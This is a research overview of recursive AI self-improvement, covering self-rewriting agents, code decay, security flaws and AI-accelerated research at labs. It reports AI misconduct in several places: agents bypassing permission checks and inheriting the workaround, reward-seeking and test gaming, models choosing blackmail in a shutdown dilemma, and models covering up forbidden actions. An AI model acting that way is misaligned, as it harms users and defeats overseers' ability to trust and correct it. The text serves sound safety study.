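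After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks it was tested on, up from 20% for the original agent. SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Later systems far exceed these scores. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), a Claude Sonnet model with a standard scaffold solved 71–75% of 55 tasks from a related collection, although these tasks were probably easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine matters mainly because it showed that a program can rewrite itself dozens of times and end up working better.

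The improvements were ones a human engineer might make. The original editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, so the system added ways to view particular lines and replace particular strings. Later agents tried each task several times, considered their earlier attempts, and made another language model call to choose the best solution.

Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the measured improvement, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. During the Polyglot run, each agent was tested on at most about 50 tasks, and the winner scored 38%. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, while the original agent's score hardly changed. The winner was still better than the original, but by about a third less than the earlier scores suggested.

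### What the archive adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The full system kept improving for longer, which suggests that its later agents had become better at editing agents. This recursive improvement depends on the task. Rewriting an agent is programming, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting agents.

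The other version had no archive. Each new agent replaced the last, provided it could still edit code, and then made the next edit. This did worse than the full system because a bad edit damaged the agent that had to repair it. Suppose a healthy agent damages itself in 20% of its edits, while a damaged agent repairs itself in only 5%. In the long run, a system that always continues from its latest version is damaged

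0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%

of the time. A system that can return to a healthy version loses just one edit whenever something goes wrong, so 80% of its edits leave it with a healthy agent.

Keeping only the best agent so far would also protect against that kind of damage, but the archive keeps agents that score lower too. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A system that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. This suggests the variety in the archive helped, though such a system might have found another route to an equally good agent.

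Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, a 1990s method in which a learner goes back through its changes to itself and undoes those that haven't led to a lasting rise in its rate of reward. A system with an archive instead keeps its old versions, so it can return to one long after it seemed unpromising.

Much of the gain carried over to conditions the system hadn't met. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

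The agents couldn't change the archive, the benchmarks or the way parents were chosen. These played the same role as Lenat's protected layer. An agent could edit its code in any way, but a rule like H59 couldn't have raised its score just by adding its name to a list. It would still have had to pass the tests or fool them. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties people care about, such as safety, repeated selection on it could make agents steadily worse in those respects.

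### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test results into suggestions for the next edit. The design also assumed that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at modifying itself, which is true of programming but of few other tasks. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

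Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, addressed both limitations by putting the improvement procedure inside the code that the agent can edit. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that rewrites hyperagents, including the rewriting part itself. The team kept the archive and ran each version of the system five times on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on unseen test tasks, where higher is better:

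| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| The same, customised by hand for each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use the right one. Results also varied widely between runs. Without an archive, the typical run failed at paper review, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.56, so at least one run probably did well. Hyperagents did significantly better than both reduced versions on both tasks, but their lead over the hand-customised system could have been due to chance. On Polyglot, they improved about as much as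 the Darwin Gödel Machine had, without a procedure designed for coding.

The hyperagents added tools for managing their own improvement. One wrote code to record the scores of each generation and calculate whether the recent average was rising. Another kept notes on what had worked. In one case, the notes recorded that generation 64 had judged papers with 61% accuracy, and that a later change had overcorrected, so that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was only 52% accurate. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection. Such notes provide negative feedback because they let the system detect and reverse an overcorrection.

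### Getting better at getting better

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved by moving it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze the procedure, so that it could rewrite the grader but not itself, and let it produce 50 new graders. The best grader typically still scored 0 with the original procedure, but the median score reached 0.63 with procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agents showed almost no such transfer, even when they came from the hand-customised version.

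Nearly all the benefit of transferring the evolved hyperagents came from their evolved procedure rather than the task code they brought with them. When the researchers transferred each part separately, the procedure reached 0.62 and the task code reached 0.10. This is unusually direct evidence that a program became better at improving programs.

It is evidence of only a single step, from a very poor procedure to a decent one. The original grader scored 0 because of its answer format, and a procedure that usually fails to fix this in 50 attempts is easy to beat. In a longer test, the researchers let the procedures keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. Those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The head start saved time but made little difference to the final score.

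For self-improvement to accelerate, the improved procedure would have to produce a further improvement at least as large or as quick, and so on. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not show that this would happen, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their main experiments, the language model, the set of tasks, the scoring method and the way of choosing parents all stayed fixed. Preliminary experiments suggest that hyperagents could also improve the way parents are chosen.

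### The fixed-ceiling bound

Any system whose quality has a fixed ceiling must eventually level off, however cleverly it rewrites itself. Let V₀ be its quality at the start, V₁ its quality after one round, and so on, and let B be a ceiling that the quality can't exceed. The gain in round t is

gₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

Adding up the gains over T rounds cancels everything except the first and last values:

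g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T = V_T − V₀ ≤ B − V₀.

The total gain is therefore at most B − V₀, the room for improvement at the start. If quality never falls, as with the best measured score in an archive, at most (B − V₀)/c rounds can bring a gain of c or more, so gains of that size eventually stop, however small c is. For example, a system that starts at 20% on a benchmark can gain five points or more at most 16 times before it reaches 100%, and one point or more at most 80 times.

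The bound doesn't determine when this will happen. A system could improve very little for a thousand rounds and then make most of its gains in one. The bound also applies to the measured score, and a percentage can't exceed 100 even if the underlying ability has no limit. Suppose an agent's odds of solving a task start at 1 to 4 and double every round. Its score goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The gains peak at 17 points and fall to 5, even though the odds keep doubling. A benchmark score that levels off is therefore weak evidence that the system's ability has leveled off.

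### When the scaffold changes but the model doesn't

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who work at the software company OnCorps, use this bound to argue that an agent's improvement levels off unless the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. They suggest that the set can grow even when nobody retrains the model. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then reuse it later to check, and so safely make, changes that it couldn't have checked before.

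They assume that each model also has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold it could build would let it pass. If both assumptions hold, freezing the model guarantees that improvement will eventually end, but not that it will be slow or steady until then. A growing set of tools isn't enough for endless improvement either, because each new tool might help less than the last.

Nobody knows how high the ultimate ceiling is, so it is unclear how reassuring it should be. Hall's example of science suggests that it could be very high. Human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, but writing, laboratories and universities, which are a kind of scaffold, have enormously extended what people can do. But a weak model may gain little from the freedom to redesign its scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process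 as it went. This approach beat more structured methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 59.5% with a new scaffold and no change to the model, so scaffolds clearly matter. But the model might have solved the same extra tasks in its old scaffold with more attempts. In that case, the new scaffold only helped it reach those solutions sooner.

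Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two, but they haven't run it. Researchers would hold the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, first running tests, then searching code, then writing and keeping tools. At each stage they would count the tasks the agent could solve at least once in many attempts. If the count levelled off at a higher value with each added ability, the scaffold would be widening what the model could reach. If it levelled off at the same value, checking for changes to the model would be enough, at least for scaffolds like these.

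The answer matters for oversight because AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues. An agent that rewrote its scaffold between assessments could therefore gain abilities that nobody checked. An agent that can rewrite its own tests could also game them.

Running more agents doesn't overcome the limit. Picking the best answer from several agents can do no better than the best of them. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks, but 30 agents from one family of models mostly failed on the same ones, and the majority was wrong on 23 of 55 tasks.

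Verifiers can easily mislead. Before relying on its own scoring program, the team tested it on solutions they knew to be correct, and it rejected them on 23 of 50 tasks. They fixed the main faults and chose a new set of tasks. A self-rewriting agent that used the first version would have rejected correct work on nearly half its tasks, with no evidence that the scorer was at fault.

### Levelling off in practice

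On the corrected benchmark, agents had up to four rounds on each task. The stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over the three rounds of revision, on a scale where 1 means passing every test. Agents stopped once they had solved a task, so later averages included more tasks with nothing left to gain, and the tasks still unsolved were harder. Both effects could lower the average gain even if the agents were not approaching a ceiling.

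Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session was a run of commits (saved sets of changes) made with AI and less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted tended to fall as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as much code as the one before.

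They then looked at 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed and found the same pattern, with each commit changing about 86% as much as the last. People make large changes first and then tidy up, so the pattern in the AI sessions doesn't necessarily reflect a limit on what the model can reach. The sessions also don't test recursive self-improvement, because the agents were editing the company's software, not themselves. And the number of changed lines doesn't measure whether the changes were good, so code that got slightly worse with every commit could produce the same curve.

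## What repeated AI editing does to code quality and safe behaviour

Programmers have known for half a century that code tends to get worse as people keep changing it. In the 1970s the computer scientists Meir Lehman and László Belády studied successive releases of IBM's OS/360 operating system, and Lehman later stated a set of laws of software evolution. The first is that a program in use has to keep changing, or it becomes less and less useful as the world around it changes. The second is that a changing program grows more complex unless somebody works to reduce the complexity.

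The second law describes a positive feedback loop. A tangled program is hard to change neatly, so the next programmer is more likely to add code without reworking what is there, which tangles it further. Programmers counter this by refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. But refactoring adds no features, so someone who counts only features will see it as wasted effort.

Tidying code can be wasted effort if the program has a short life. Suppose each change makes the next one take 2% more work, and preventing this by tidying adds 20% to the work of each change. Tidying then takes 19 changes to save more work than it adds. But by the hundredth change, an untidied program takes seven times as much work to change as it did at first.

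### Extending the same program again and again

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested whether AI agents follow Lehman's second law. They wrote 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight steps, with 196 steps in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to support two more languages, search by the structure of the code, fix what it finds, and finally support three further languages. At each step the agent sees the new request and its own earlier code, but not the later requests or the tests used to grade its work. If it writes Python's rules into every part of the tool at the first step, adding the other languages at the second will be harder.

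The team measured two kinds of decay. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function counts for

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is roughly the number of separate routes through the function, and any function with more than 10 routes counts as complicated. Take a program with one function of 100 lines and 12 routes, and ten functions of 16 lines and 3 routes each. The large function counts for 120 and the small ones for 12 apiece, so erosion is 50%. If the agent squeezes the next feature into the large function, taking it to 144 lines and 18 routes, erosion rises to 64%. If it writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 43%.

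The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop that had a separate but nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Most of the added verbosity was this kind of copying. Duplication nearly doubled, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

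No agent completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of the steps. This is a harsh standard, because a mistake at step two can also make the agent fail every later step. The share of steps on which agents passed the tests of basic function fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost of a step more than doubled. The eroded code may have caused these changes, or the later features may simply have been harder.

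For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 34% in these projects and 68% in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 19% in the projects and 44% in the agents' code. Hobby projects scored about as well as famous ones, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents with elite programmers.

The team also reports that agents' code eroded five times as fast per step as the human projects. That figure deserves less weight because the steps aren't comparable. An agent's step is a whole new feature, while a human step is the gap between two commits picked at random from a project's history, which could contain a one-line fix or a year's work. Comparing how often code got worse at all is safer, and the gap on that measure is much smaller. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, as Lehman would have expected.

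### Newer models and better instructions

The benchmark covers several generations of model from the same developers. These are their averages over all steps:

| Model | Steps passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 70% | 43% |
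| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 76% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.6% | 72% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 76% | 51% |

OpenAI's models wrote cleaner code with each generation, while Anthropic's wrote slightly messier code. Kimi, a Chinese model, more than doubled its pass rate, but its code got worse on both measures. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily write code that is easier to extend. All these models are now out of date, and the table shows no clear trend from which to predict how their successors will do.

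Instructions affected code quality more than a new model generation did. When three GPT models were given a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. That makes its code less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise, though the human projects were mostly bigger and older, so the comparison may favour the agent. But the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A second prompt, which told the agent to write a plan first, had similar but weaker effects on quality and lowered the pass rate of all three models.

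Neither prompt reliably stopped the decay. Code started cleaner but then deteriorated by an average of 1.3 percentage points a step. At that rate, GPT 5.5's cleaner code would decline to the human average after about ten more steps. Only GPT 5.4 with the list of bad habits finished with better code than it started with. The prompts told agents how to write code, but neither set aside a step for simplifying existing code, which is the remedy that follows from Lehman's second law.

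### Security flaws that nobody asked for

Messy code may still be safe to run. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested security directly using ten short pieces of C and Java code, such as a password checker, that scanning tools and expert reviewers had found free of flaws. They asked GPT-4o to improve each piece and fed the result back with the same kind of request for ten rounds, with nobody correcting the code in between.

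Versions from the first round averaged 2.1 security flaws, and those from the last three rounds averaged 6.2. Across all ten samples, requests for new features led to 158 flaws, requests for speed to 124, and vague requests to make the code better to 67. Even requests to improve security led to 38.

When asked to speed up a sample function that allocates memory, GPT-4o removed the bounds check in the first round, which had stopped the program from writing outside the memory it owns. On ordinary inputs, the function works just as well without the check and runs slightly faster, so the change was an improvement by the standard in the request. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes for infecting bacteria in the same way. By the tenth round, the function had a custom memory system and intricate pointer arithmetic that could corrupt other data.

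The requests for security failed differently. GPT-4o tended to replace standard encryption functions with its own, or to add layers of protection that didn't fit together. Each 10% rise in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws. Complexity could be a cause, but complexity and flaws also both grew with the number of rounds.

Shukla and colleagues ran a small experiment on an old model. Their most quoted result, a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the starting code had no known flaws, so the percentage must be measured from some later version. The loop also accepted every version. Most programmers would include a check, and scanners like the ones the team used to count flaws could have screened out some versions.

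Recognising a flaw doesn't guarantee fixing it. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), which studies repeated AI repair of server configuration code, cites an earlier finding that more than 98% of GPT-4o's explanations of security flaws were accurate, yet repairs guided by those explanations didn't always remove the flaw.

### How an agent keeps a bad habit

Agents that update themselves can lose safe behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents' changes to their own models, memory, tools and workflows, and found that all four kinds of change could lead to harm, even in agents built on the best models of the time. Some agents became less safe than the models they started from. Some created insecure tools and then reused them. Others learned during use to pursue good ratings at the expense of the task. For example, a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with happy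 customers might begin to offer refunds nobody had requested. Telling agents to be careful helped, but fell far short of solving the problem.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain how a single lapse can become permanent. They imagine two coding agents that both find a way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses it again in later work. Developers then train a new model on records of that work, and the new model learns the shortcut. Only the second case has the ingredients of evolution: a new variant appears, the scoring selects it, and later versions inherit it.

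A workaround can become the most common method even if it succeeds only modestly more often than the proper one. Suppose the workaround finishes 95% of tasks, the proper method finishes 80%, and each round reuses methods in proportion to their success. The ratio of workarounds to proper methods then grows by about 19% a round. A workaround that starts in 1% of cases becomes the majority after 27 rounds.

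If the scoring includes a permission check that catches only one violation in five, the workaround's success rate falls to 76%, which is below 80%, and it dies out. Gong and colleagues recommend putting safety checks at this point, where the system decides which changes to keep. The example suggests that even a poor check can work if it removes the advantage of cheating. But like any verifier used over many rounds, it will fail if there is a kind of workaround it never catches.

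An agent can also inherit an unsafe habit that began as a safe action. When it condenses an experience into a general rule, it may leave out the conditions that made the action safe, such as the user having given permission that day. Deleting the original memory may not help once other skills and models are based on it.

So far this is mostly a theory of what could happen. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies they draw on show individual failures, not necessarily risks that build up over rounds of self-improvement. Similar failures in several descendants also don't prove inheritance, because each may have developed the same failure separately.

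### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

Selection also acts inside a model during reinforcement learning, because training favours the attempts that score best. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score better than average by an amount A, then each batch of training adds

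c × π × A

to the logarithm of its weight, where c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The report finds that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning is a useful guide to its frequency afterwards, but that the frequency can change dramatically, and that including the behaviour's advantage in score makes the prediction more accurate.

The factor π means rare behaviours spread very slowly at first, because the model seldom tries them and so training seldom reinforces them. If a behaviour with a steady advantage takes 1,000 batches to climb from 1% of attempts to 10%, the formula implies it took about 9,500 to climb from 0.1% to 1%. A developer who checked a few hundred attempts now and then would probably see nothing for most of the run, then a rapid takeover.

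Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to use it to measure how strongly each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. Developers could then change the pressure that produces a bad trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. They tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

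One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A model might consider rigging the tests for its code, decide that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead. This model has sought reward without hacking it, but it behaves well only while it expects cheating to be caught.

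The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single exercise, a trick that works only on that exercise can benefit from all of them. If developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 exercises, each such trick can benefit from only 100, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a post, finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can win however rare it is at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

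The same reasoning applies to good habits. Doing what the user asked also scores well whenever the grader is right, and reward-seeking does better only when the grader is wrong. Varied training should therefore favour some general strategy, but which one depends on how often the grader makes exploitable mistakes.

Evidence from real training runs suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences, but doesn't always. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Each version was taught that its grader preferred one thing and that someone else, such as its users, preferred another. The later versions followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*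 (2026), the forum user vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect.

### When safety training carries over

If training can spread bad traits, it might also instil good ones that last. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports what worked at Anthropic. Its main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

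Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered the figure only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the figure fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

Training on a very different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced almost the same results on the dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the data. This model also did better than the others on a broader audit of its behaviour. Because the dilemma results were so similar, they couldn't show which kind of training had made the model safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn against training on material that resembles the test, because it can improve the test results without fixing most of the problem.

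They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Varying ordinary safety exercises by adding descriptions of tools also made behaviour on the dilemmas improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools. This is consistent with the Apollo prediction, since varied training spreads general habits and the graders here were rewarding harmlessness.

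The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because the later training used exercises that reward harmless behaviour, which favoured the same habits. The result doesn't show that those habits would survive long training that rewarded cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat under those conditions.

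Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His assessment is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it reflects experience with much newer models than the ones Kutasov's team mostly studied. The two accounts are compatible, because the first attempt in *Teaching Claude Why* also generalised poorly and the team needed many tries to find methods that did better.

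A repeated process can also improve safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of another model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and scored it on safety benchmarks. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception and flattery. Their best methods greatly reduced the problem while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The gains persisted on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

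The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had warned that repeated selection could erode qualities a benchmark doesn't measure. These agents avoided that on the ten problems because the score included safety. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measured. Harder problems, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, have no reliable score for an agent to improve.

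## The loop at AI companies: AI systems used to build their successors

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents improved another model on problems people had chosen. AI companies now run a similar loop on their own products, in which each model helps build its successor. As of late 2026, people still take part at several points in this loop.

### What the models do and what people do

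*When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the loop at Anthropic, where they work and which makes the Claude models. Staff choose a problem and decide what would count as solving it. Claude writes the code, runs the experiments and hands parts of the job to other agents, sometimes for hours at a time. Another copy of Claude checks each proposed change for bugs. People also review code and judge which results to trust. When a stronger model is ready, it takes over Claude's share of the work on the next one.

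Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is probably an underestimate, because the rest includes automatically generated files. The Chinese financial outlet 金融界 (2026) reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* that the share passed 90% in September, citing an amended filing with the US securities regulator. According to the same filing, daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

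Favaro and Clark had reported an eightfold rise in lines of code for the second quarter, but said even that almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In the *Notes* (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone are making individual researchers at the company more than twice as productive.

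Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. They closed 97% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

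Models are less good at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models to suggest a better step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by September, Anthropic was describing Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development.

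### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

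The estimate comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's version of this index rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

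Outsiders can't check the most important part of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

The forum user nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a rival explanation in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This would also explain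 why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be part of the baseline.

METR's staff saw data that nostalgebraist didn't, so their view deserves weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also points out that the public models are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models aren't. Still, the evidence for the doubling is much stronger than the evidence for its cause.

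If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and only algorithms have sped up, algorithmic progress must have tripled to double the total. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on experiments, which need computing power, it grows as the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

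### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper change in a narrower measure, how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Its chief scientist published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses them. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of the training data. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Its logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

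This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Two general capability indexes show no break like the one in the loss. METR researchers have suggested that this mismatch could arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis.

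The sudden fall may also have little to do with AI doing research. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied this backlog of human work to larger and larger training runs, using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. That seems right, because catching up after a delay bends a graph in the same way as the start of a self-reinforcing loop.

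### When progress speeds itself up

A simple model shows under what conditions the loop would keep accelerating. Let A be the efficiency of a company's AI software. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling A lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour L is proportional to A. In suitable units, L = A.

More labour speeds up research, but usually by less than its own increase, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments to finish. Let the speed of research therefore grow as L^λ, where λ is typically below 1. Each advance also makes the next one harder to find, so divide by A^β, where β measures how quickly research gets harder. The proportional growth rate of A is then

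(1/A) dA/dt = kL^λ/A^β,

where k is a constant. Substituting A for L and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and each doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer, but progress never stops or reverses. These are the doubling times in years if A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year:

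| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
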